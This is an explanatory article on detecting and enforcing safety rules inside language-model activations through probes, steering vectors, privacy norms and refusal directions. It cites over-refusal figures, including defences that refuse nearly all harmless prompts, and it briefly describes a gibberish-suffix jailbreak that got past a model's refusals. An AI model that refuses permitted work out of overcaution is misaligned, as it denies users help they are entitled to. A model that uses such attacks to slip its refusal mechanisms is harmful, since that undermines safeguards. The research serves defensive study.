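# Representing abstract safety constraints in language model activations and enforcing them as rules

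## What does it mean to enforce a safety rule inside a language model?

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models want them to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or a stranger's medical history. One long-established method is refusal training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training and keeps afterwards) so that it declines harmful requests. Another is an external text classifier, a second program that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks whatever it scores as harmful, without changing the model. Enforcing a safety rule inside the model means checking whether the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer meet a condition, and intervening if they do.

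Enforcing a safety rule inside the model is useful because harm is abstract, meaning that no fixed wording marks it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming verb but only asks how to stop a running program. A request for help with fraud, on the other hand, can be polite.

Many safety notions also depend on context, so the same content can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) studies this with 500 matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's diagnosis of depression either with a consulting specialist, to decide on a treatment, or with friends at a dinner party. A filter that searches for the word "depression" treats the two scenarios alike. Company policies also depend on context. *Programming Refusal with Conditional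 Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) points out that medical advice may be harmful from one chatbot and the whole purpose of another.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's list, using information from the tokens before it, and adds the update to the list, so earlier results carry forward. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

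An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. That makes about 131,000 numbers per token, or about 13 million for a 100-token prompt, with no labels showing what each number represents.

Reading a concept out of a model requires choosing which layer and which tokens to examine. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, searched all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for three behaviours. Deception was clearest at layer 12, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) at layer 19, and awareness of high stakes at layer 20. For high stakes, detectors that used every token did better than those that used only the last one, presumably because the stakes depend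 on the whole situation. For sycophancy, detectors that used only the last token did best, since the replies in that dataset differed mainly in their final word.

### Concepts as directions

A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and in the same way a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The geometry works the same way in both, and a direction is an arrow in the space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to arrows, and the further an activation lies along an arrow, the more of that concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects the idea's popularity to a 2013 finding that, in an early language model, subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if a single arrow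 stood for gender.

The strong version of this claim, that every concept has its own straight direction, is false because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts have one, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those concepts. The survey's solution is to limit each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of data.

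Whether researchers can find a concept in a model's activations can depend on how they define it. In one of the survey's cases, researchers trained a small model on moves from the board game Othello. When they tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, they were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When they instead tried to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. A failed search for "harm" or "privacy" might likewise mean only that the model's categories differ from the researcher's.

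Being able to read a concept from a model's activations does not prove that the model relies on it when it writes. To test that, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes. Changing one concept without disturbing others is hard, because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual explanation, called superposition, in which the directions that represent concepts overlap, so pushing the activation along one also moves it a little along others.

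### Finding a direction and scoring a case

Researchers find a direction by contrast. They collect texts that show a concept and texts that do not, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the texts with the concept and μ⁻ the average of those without it, the difference in means is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so it helps to match them closely. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter, a single token. An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used just one pair of prompts; averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise. The averaging method is crude, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input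 Optimisation* (2026) still adopts it as the simpler, well-supported choice.

Suppose a toy model has activations of only two numbers, and take six invented requests, three safe and three unsafe.

| Request | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe A | (1, 2) | 8 |
| Safe B | (2, 1) | 10 |
| Safe C | (3, 3) | 18 |
| Unsafe D | (5, 4) | 28 |
| Unsafe E | (6, 5) | 34 |
| Unsafe F | (7, 3) | 34 |

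The safe requests average (2, 2) and the unsafe ones (6, 4), so v = (4, 2). An activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v. The average safe request scores 4×2 + 2×2 = 12, and the average unsafe request scores 4×6 + 2×4 = 32. A natural threshold is the midpoint, 22. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the boundary for one of its detectors this way. A seventh request, with activation (6, 3), scores 4×6 + 2×3 = 30, which is above 22, so the detector flags it.

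This detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, adds a constant called the bias, and compares the result with a threshold. The score is w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. In the example, w = (4, 2), and a bias of −22 moves the threshold to zero. Logistic regression is the usual alternative to computing the weights by subtraction. It adjusts w and b until the probe separates the labelled examples as well as it can.

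Logistic regression and the difference in means can produce different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which an unrelated concept overlaps with the one of interest. Logistic regression then adjusts its weights to avoid the interference, which can help it classify the training examples, but its direction no longer matches the concept itself. One would therefore expect logistic regression to be better for detecting a concept and the difference in means to be better for changing a model. Bajwa and Poesio found this pattern for deception and high stakes but the reverse for sycophancy, partly because of how the sycophancy dataset was built.

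### Steering

A direction found in this way can also change an activation. Additive steering replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

while the model runs. The number α sets the strength, and its sign decides which way the activation moves. In the toy model, α = 1 carries the average safe request from (2, 2) exactly onto the average unsafe one at (6, 4). With α = −0.5, the flagged request moves from (6, 3) to (4, 2), where it scores 20 and falls below the threshold. The weights stay as they were, and without the addition the model behaves as before.

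Moving a model's activations across a boundary may not change its behaviour. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama 3.1 8B towards deception, its yes-or-no judgements of whether a dialogue was deceptive shifted, but its replies became hardly more deceptive. Strong steering also makes the text incoherent. With the difference-in-means direction for sycophancy, both α = 2 and α = −2 reduced the replies to the lowest score on a ten-point coherence scale. Panickssery and colleagues had already encountered this problem and kept their multipliers small.

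### Read, test, act

A complete activation rule reads a concept as a score, such as the 30 above, compares the score with a threshold, and acts on the result. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible actions: stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared text, or steer the activations.

A constraint is a condition that activations must satisfy, such as a score of at most 22. A rule pairs a condition with the action to take when it holds. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) imposes many constraints at once, and the activations that satisfy all of them form the safe region. The toy model has a single constraint, so its safe region is everything on one side of a straight line.

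The test makes a rule selective. In work on conditional steering, Lee and colleagues added a "refusal" direction to a small Qwen model's activations on every request, and the model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. They then added the refusal direction only when a second direction detected a harmful prompt. The model answered the euro question again, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country, and it still refused to write a story that romanticises suicide.

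The read-and-act scheme goes back to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), who named the field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into "reading" and "control". One of their experiments shows why people thought the approach was promising for safety. They ran 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions through the open model Vicuna-13B and extracted a direction for harmfulness from the paired differences. This direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, text that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. One jailbreak, a string of near-gibberish at the end of the prompt, got past Vicuna's refusals most of the time. The direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, which showed that the activations still contained the information that the request was harmful.

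Zou and colleagues then used the harmfulness direction to amplify the reading, adding the direction when an activation already leaned towards harm and subtracting it when the activation leaned away. Moving a harmful request to the "harmless" side instead might simply lead the model to answer it. Under the gibberish attack, Vicuna's refusals of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%. The paper reports that adding the direction to every request, with no test, leads to too many refusals of harmless ones, but in its figures the two versions differ by at most two percentage points on harmless requests.

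### Counting the failures

That experiment used two measures the field relies on. The attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, fell from 84% to 17%. Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, rose from 2% to 8%.

The attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless prompts are each easy to improve alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defences that do about equally well against attacks. The undefended model refused 53% of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. With one defence it refused 66%, and with the other it refused nearly all of them.

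The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, whatever the model then answers. Suppose the seventh request in the toy example, which scored 30, was the programmer's question about killing a process. The detector has then flagged one of four harmless requests, a false positive rate of 25%. No threshold classifies all seven requests correctly, because this harmless question scored higher than unsafe request D, which scored 28. Raising the threshold to 31 would clear the question but also let D through.

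Each threshold gives a different trade-off between missed detections and false alarms, so researchers often compare detectors using a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the toy example, the unsafe request scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one unsafe and one safe request, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

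A working rule still needs a threshold, and the right choice depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch.

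## Do models represent norms that depend on context?

A detector for sensitive topics can't distinguish Alex's doctor consulting a specialist from the same doctor gossiping about Alex at dinner. Privacy is a good test of whether activations represent more than the topic, because an existing theory already defines what the context consists of.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The theory is called contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular settings and argues on that basis against surveillance in public places. Information about people can flow freely as long as each flow follows the norms of its setting, so privacy in this sense isn't secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of people who report their earnings to the tax authority and lose no privacy by doing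 so. A priest who repeats a confession to a third party, however, violates a norm.

Five parameters describe an information flow. When Alex's doctor talks to a specialist, the sender is the doctor, the recipient is the specialist, the subject is Alex and the information type is a diagnosis. The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, under a warrant or for money. Nissenbaum holds that a description should normally give all five, since people fill in the missing ones differently and then disagree about the case. Comparing flows parameter by parameter also shows what a new technology has changed. For example, people in the street can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching through a street camera. The camera therefore removes a transmission principle, reciprocity, even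 if, as its defenders may say, any passer-by could see the same people.

The theory also recognises that established norms can be bad. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in their favour, then judges them by whose interests they serve and whether they support wider values, such as political freedom, and the purpose of the setting. For example, patients who expect their records to reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine.

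Research on language models tends to omit this last step, and often some of the parameters. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models and concluded that eight had replaced its definition of privacy with another, such as keeping sensitive data from leaking or complying with a statute. But photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes the same criticism. This matters for activations because a probe learns whatever its labels contain, so a "privacy" probe may have learned to detect sensitive topics or illegal acts.

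### Reading appropriateness from activations

Wang and colleagues looked for representations of contextual integrity in four open models with seven or eight billion weights each: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 2. Each of their 500 matched pairs, including the doctor and dinner party example, contrasts a proper flow of information with an improper one. They put each scenario in a prompt that stops just before the verdict ("From a privacy standpoint, this practice is") and recorded the activation at the last token.

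They then looked for a privacy direction in two ways, by fitting a linear probe with logistic regression and by applying principal component analysis to the differences between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out (the first principal component), then the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on.

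On the researchers' own templates, the probe separated proper from improper flows perfectly at its best layer. The principal-component method's AUROC rose from 0.53 in early layers to above 0.90 in deep ones.

The harder test was ConfAIde, a benchmark based on surveys of people's privacy expectations and introduced in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Its second tier has 98 one-sentence vignettes, such as your doctor collecting information about your health to treat you. Here the first principal component scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Three components scored 0.77, and five or ten scored slightly lower. The probe, trained only on the synthetic pairs, scored up to 0.84, depending on the layer.

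Wang and colleagues conclude that contextual privacy, unlike honesty or harm, doesn't lie along a single direction. The probe's result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because a linear probe also ranks the vignettes along a single direction. That direction scored 0.84, although principal component analysis didn't find it.

The procedure may explain why. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted the average difference between the paired activations before they ran the analysis. In the toy model with safe and unsafe requests, the average difference was (4, 2), the same direction the detector used. If every pair differed by (4, 2), the subtraction would leave nothing for the analysis to find. The analysis instead finds how the pairs differ from one another, which can be expected to take several components. The result still shows that the models carry some signal about appropriateness,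 and that this signal transfers from one set of templates to another with different wording.

### Separate subspaces for separate parameters

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the theory's parameters are represented separately. They took the three they consider decisive (information type, recipient and transmission principle), wrote 100 base scenarios for each, and gave the chosen parameter five values in turn, for a total of 1,500 examples. In one scenario that varies the recipient, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness and has Jordan's permission to talk about it. The person who asks is a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist, and nothing else changes.

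Using the recipient examples, they searched for the directions that best separate the five recipients. Separating five groups takes at most four directions, which span a subspace, a flat slice of the full activation space. A classifier trained on only the part of each activation inside this subspace identified the recipient with perfect accuracy.

For the cross-projection test, they projected the information-type examples onto the recipient slice and trained a classifier to name the information type. It was right about 20% of the time, which is chance for five options. Across all four models, the other mismatched combinations gave accuracies between 19% and 27%. A separate check on the angles between the three parameters' main directions supported this result, though only narrowly for Mistral.

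So the recipient slice holds almost nothing about the type of information, and vice versa. This is decent evidence that the models represent the components of a privacy judgement separately, but much weaker evidence that they represent norms. The classifier in this test identifies the recipient, not whether telling that person is acceptable, so a model that only distinguishes the words "journalist" and "specialist" would pass.

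### Does a readable verdict mean that the model holds the norm?

A probe could score well on the matched pairs even if the model hasn't combined the features of the context. In each pair the recipient and the transmission principle change together, so "dinner party" and "casual conversation" always appear in the improper version, and the probe could pick up on those words alone. The prompt also asks for a verdict, so the probe reads the activations just before the model judges privacy. A model may be able to judge correctly when asked but not use that judgment otherwise.

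The transfer to ConfAIde is evidence against plain word-matching, but a general impression that something sounds improper could transfer just as well. Ruling that out would require cases where the same recipient is acceptable under one condition and unacceptable under another, so that the answer can't be predicted from any single element.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a test of this kind for written rules. They first gave a small Llama model a rule followed by a scenario, and used a difference-in-means probe to score whether the scenario complied. The probe's AUROC was 0.952. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, its AUROC was 0.955, and substituting a rule from an unrelated field did not reduce performance either. The probe had learned what violations generally sound like, and its performance did not depend on the rule,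 which they call rule blindness.

Their crossed test has 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. In an invented example, one rule requires firms to delete data within 90 days and the other requires them to keep it for at least 90 days. One firm kept its data for 400 days and another for 30. Each firm breaks one rule and obeys the other, so a detector has to combine the rule and the scenario to tell whether the firm complied.

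The ready-made probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on this test, and the best probe trained on the crossed examples scored 0.67. A guard model designed to read a custom policy scored 0.535. In a separate experiment, the same guard cited the right clause more than 90% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced the clause with its permissive counterpart.

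A language model that had to answer in one token also scored at chance. The same model scored 0.849 when it could reason step by step first, although Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 of the templates and with a single prompt. This suggests that a model may not have worked out whether a rule applies by the time it finishes reading, in which case a probe at that point would have nothing to detect. Familiar social norms could be easier, since training text contains many examples of doctors and gossips but very few data-retention policies. The privacy pairs can't be used to test this because they don't vary their elements independently.

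Legal principles are even more abstract. One researcher had Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, score how far the opinion in each of 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, including Roe v. Wade and Brown v. Board of Education, rested on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The researcher then gave several open models the facts of each case and the list of principles, and tried to predict the scores from the activation at the last token. For most models that had gone through instruction training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the predictions beat those from shuffled scores over 99% of the time. The method mostly failed for the same models before that stage, though Qwen 2.5 32B was an exception to the pattern.

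Forty-nine cases are very few for activations with thousands of numbers, and the models may simply have recognised these famous disputes. When Gemma 2 27B was steered by adding a principle's direction, the principle entered the model's opinion in 11 of 25 cases. Subtracting the direction removed the principle in five cases but made it more prominent in seven.

### The gap between encoding a norm and following it

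Wang and colleagues also tested how the models behave when they aren't asked for a judgment. They wrote 200 role-plays, half of which call for discretion and half of which make sharing appropriate. In one, the model plays someone to whom Alex has confided an eating disorder, and a colleague asks at a team lunch whether Alex is all right. Llama 3.1 8B revealed private information in 42.5% of the role-plays, as graded by a second language model. If sharing never counts as a leak in the half where it is appropriate, that is 85 of the 100 role-plays that call for discretion.

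On the third tier of ConfAIde, which has 270 stories about keeping a secret, Llama 3.1 leaked the secret in 24.1% of cases and Qwen in 38.5%. The same models had perfectly separated proper from improper information flows in the templates. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch a privacy awareness gap and infer that the models have the norm but don't act on it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the activations and the behaviour come from different prompts. The role-play also tells the model to answer as Cameron would, and many real people in Cameron's position would share the information.

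*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, taking both the activation and the answer from the same request. The researchers showed pictures to four models that accept images and asked where each picture was taken. A precise answer is acceptable for a landmark but may not be for a private home. Human annotators had labeled each image with how specific the answer should be: nothing as specific as a country; a country or city; or the exact place.

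The models' answers matched the proper level between 28% and 47% of the time, while linear probes on the last token before the answer matched it between 54% and 59% of the time. The models' activations therefore hold information that the answers don't reflect. But with only three levels to choose from, probe accuracy below 60% is far from the perfect separation on templated text. When Chen and colleagues also asked the models directly which level was permissible, the answers were right 44.9% of the time on average, compared with 61.5% for a readout from the activations.

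### Steering along three axes

To close the gap, Wang and colleagues took the main direction for each of the three parameters from their synthetic examples and added all three at once, in five of the model's layers:

h' = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

For the role-plays with α = 1, the paper reports remaining leakage of 5.0% in one table but 0.5% in the accompanying text. Only 0.5% is consistent with the stated improvement of 98.8%, because a fall from 42.5% to 5.0% is an improvement of 88.2%.

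On the secret-keeping stories in ConfAIde, steering Llama 3.1 along any one axis at α = 0.5 raised its leakage from 24.1% to between 53.3% and 62.6%, while steering along all three lowered it to 2.6%. Wang and colleagues explain that the axes complement each other. The unsteered model already follows the norm in part, they say, and steering along one axis upsets the balance between the axes without adjusting the other two.

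Their scores for general quality suggest a less favorable explanation. They had the steered Llama 3.1 follow 200 everyday instructions unrelated to privacy, and a second model graded the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Steering of Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage on ConfAIde stories | Helpfulness on everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 4.58 |
| One privacy direction, α = 0.5 | 47.4% | 4.13 |
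| One privacy direction, α = 1 | 21.9% | 1.07 |
| Three axes, α = 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.04 |
| Three axes, α = 1 | 0.0% | 1.00 |

Leakage falls below its starting point only in the rows where the model can no longer do ordinary work. The model leaks less there partly because it can't write sensible replies. Some of the damage comes from the size of the push, since three perpendicular vectors of length 0.5 add up to one of about 0.87. But breakdown can't fully explain the lower leakage, because the single direction at α = 1 reduced helpfulness just as much and still left leakage at 21.9%. The choice of directions seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues suggest tuning the strength of each axis separately to reduce the damage.

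With α = 1, the three axes also cut leakage on ConfAIde for Mistral (from 25.9% to 1.9%) and for Qwen (from 38.5% to 15.2%). On Llama 2, leakage instead rose from 23.7% to 27.4% at the lower strength and to 43.3% at the higher one.

The theory has five parameters, so the researchers also added directions for the sender and the subject. With these added, Llama 3.1 leaked in 16.0% of the role-plays, and Llama 2's leak rate rose from 52% to 88%. This suggests that the three original axes aren't simply the theory laid out in activation space.

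### Enforcing the norm or saying less

Sharing the secret is never the right answer in the ConfAIde stories, so they can't show whether a steered model follows the norm or just withholds more information in general.

Sharing is right in half of the 200 role-plays, so a model that always withheld information would score 50% on the compliance rate Wang and colleagues report, which is the percentage of replies that correctly withhold or share. The unsteered model scored 57.5%, compared with 68.5% when steered along one direction and 90.0% when steered along three axes. Fine-tuning the weights towards the same single privacy direction gave 84.0%, so three-axis steering had a small advantage over training.

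The 90% result, which appears to show that the steered model still shares information when it should, is hard to reconcile with its performance on everyday tasks. At the same steering strength, it received the lowest possible grade there for both helpfulness and coherence. The grading prompt may partly explain this discrepancy. The version in the paper includes the statement that the assistant should not reveal the information. If the grader received the same wording for the role-plays where sharing is fine, an evasive or empty reply could have passed there too.

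Adding the same vector to every input has a more basic problem. Privacy norms are conditional (e.g. "share with the specialist, but not with the dinner guests"), and a fixed vector contains no such condition. Later layers may respond to the vector differently in different contexts, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

Adding a fixed vector can still reduce privacy leaks without badly harming the model if it's applied lightly. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) used a single vector to reduce leaks of private details in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The vector was added only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. The share of reasoning texts with a leak fell from 72.7% to 59.5% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, whose answer-quality score rose slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 38.5% to 31.6%, and the quality score dropped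 from 0.758 to 0.710. Most of the leaks remained in both models.

Chen and colleagues made the steering depend on the input. Their method estimates the proper level of disclosure by comparing a score, computed from the activation at the end of the prompt, with two thresholds. If the image calls for discretion, the method adds a vector that makes the answer vaguer. If a precise answer is fine, it adds one that makes the answer more specific. If the score is between the thresholds, it adds nothing. They compared this method with adding the first vector to every input. The results for Llama 3.2 11B Vision were as follows.

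| Method | Answers at the proper level | Too specific | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Same vector on every input | 44.4% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| Vector chosen by context | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.5% | 12.3% | 27.2% |

Using the same vector in every context mostly reduced one error while increasing the other, as a general increase in reticence would. Choosing the vector by context reduced both errors on three of the four models, though on the fourth slightly more answers were too vague. It also lowered scores on general image-question benchmarks by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 tests, far less than the collapse under three-axis steering.

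Fine-tuning still matched the proper level more often on two of the four models, including Llama. Misreading the context only partly explains this. When Chen and colleagues gave the method the correct level for every image, Llama's accuracy rose to just 65.4%, and about a third of its answers were still too specific or too vague.

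## What does a trained refusal respond to inside the model?

In the privacy experiments, models often gave answers that did not reflect a judgement researchers could read from their activations. Harm is a better case for studying that gap because companies train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a distinctive behaviour, so researchers can look separately for the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse.

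*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space, now called the refusal direction. The usual way of finding it is to contrast harmful requests, which the model nearly always refuses, with harmless ones, which it nearly always answers. The resulting direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture, though many researchers assumed that it represented harm as well as refusal.

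### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the model's representation of harmfulness from that of refusal by studying the model's mistakes. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to close the user's turn. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, activations for harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and those for harmless requests that it answered formed another.

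At the last token of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered lay closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it mistakenly refused lay closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, activations instead grouped by whether the model answered or refused.

In their summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise another possible explanation. By the end of the prompt, the model might have mistaken the harmful request for a harmless one, in which case the second grouping would also be about harm. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions.

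Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test can distinguish a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. The model is told that a user wants to make a cake, and has to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. It answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". A more telling example in their slides replaces the cake with a bomb. The model correctly answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", as if making a bomb were harmless. A direction that represented harm should favour "Certainly" here, so the refusal direction seems to favour the words that begin a refusal, whatever the question.

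In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, which supports the distinction. The cosine of the angle between them was about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

Later work suggests that the separation varies by model and layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the reply inversion test on newer models. Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5 14B. It initially reversed 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, but none in a rerun that matched the size of the push and compared it with random directions. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge only in the late layers.

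In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip layers to save computation, recognizing a harmful prompt did not always lead to a refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already scored as dangerous on a probe at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. For the same prompt, running or skipping a single later layer could determine whether the model refused.

### One refusal direction or several

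The refusal direction has more structure than the 2024 result suggested. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone built from two directions contains every direction between them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones.

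The basis directions of a cone are perpendicular to one another but may not be separate mechanisms, because each layer mixes the numbers it receives. Changing an activation along one direction in an early layer can therefore alter how far later activations lie along another. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that don't affect one another in this way in any layer, and found several that still affected refusal. They conclude that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

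Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including help with crime, hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

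Steering along any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model handled half of each kind properly. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. The refusals differed only in wording. For example, the direction from requests that assume the model has a body led it to stress that it isn't human. The researchers explain this with a tool that splits activations into many small features, few of them active at once. The 11 directions share a core of features for refusing, along with other features that affect style.

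Steering a model towards refusal makes it more likely to refuse, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, which needed a separate test for whether a request was harmful.

### A moral subspace that forms before refusal training

If the refusal direction doesn't stand for harm, it must get its information from somewhere else in the model. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal draws on everything a model has learned about right and wrong. The tests mainly used OLMo-3 7B, whose developer, Ai2, releases copies saved at many points in training.

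Reblitz-Richardson began with three collections of moral texts (short stories, fables and everyday judgements) and paired each text with a neutral counterpart. For example, a woman might return extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake in the moral version, and only count her change in the neutral one. For each collection, subtracting the mean activation on the neutral texts from the mean activation on the moral texts gives one direction. The three directions span a three-dimensional space called the moral subspace.

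The model developed its moral subspace during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. After 1,000 steps, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999. The first stage of instruction training then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and the later stages left it there.

The refusal direction has a different history, because instruction training seems to build most of it. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor from the same contrast between requests in the model before instruction training. Its cosine with the final refusal direction was 0.155. Two unrelated directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.012, and 95% of random directions matched to the spread of the model's activations stayed below 0.070, so the precursor is real but weak. It also didn't grow into the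 final direction as pretraining went on, since the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late checkpoints.

Joad and colleagues cite contrary work from 2024, in which Kissane and colleagues found that models already refuse a substantial number of requests before instruction training. This suggests that the training strengthens a tendency to refuse that is already present. Both findings could be true if refusals before instruction training depend on a different direction from the one found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests.

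Reblitz-Richardson calls what the moral subspace holds "moral comprehension", which may overstate it. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 training checkpoints the paper examined, including the earliest. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports a similar result for harmful text, an AUROC of about 0.9 in a model that had barely begun training. It says this is probably because a few telling words are enough to identify such text. Reblitz-Richardson's stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changes the activations.

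### The interchange test

The experiment uses pairs of requests that resemble each other in wording but deserve opposite treatment, such as a plan to embezzle an employer's money and a plan to handle it honestly. The model processes both requests. The researcher then copies activations from one run into the other and measures how far the score along the refusal direction moves. Next comes the same swap restricted to a slice of activation space, with everything outside the slice left as it was. The result is a ratio:

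transfer = (change in score when only the slice is swapped) ÷ (change in score when everything is swapped)

Suppose the honest request has activation (2, 2) and the embezzlement request has activation (6, 4). A full swap turns (2, 2) into (6, 4), while a swap restricted to the slice, here the first axis, gives (6, 2). If the full swap raises the refusal score by 10 points and the restricted swap raises it by 3, the transfer is 0.3, so about 30% of the information that moves the refusal score lies in that slice.

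For this test, Reblitz-Richardson used a wider version of the moral subspace, with up to 16 directions, and measured both the refusal score and the score along a direction for moral judgement. This direction separates activations just before the model approves of something from those just before it disapproves.

| Moral directions swapped in OLMo-3 | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
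|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

As directions are added to the slice, it captures more of what drives the moral judgement, but its effect on refusal stops growing after three directions. Most of what drives the refusal score (76%) lies outside the moral subspace.

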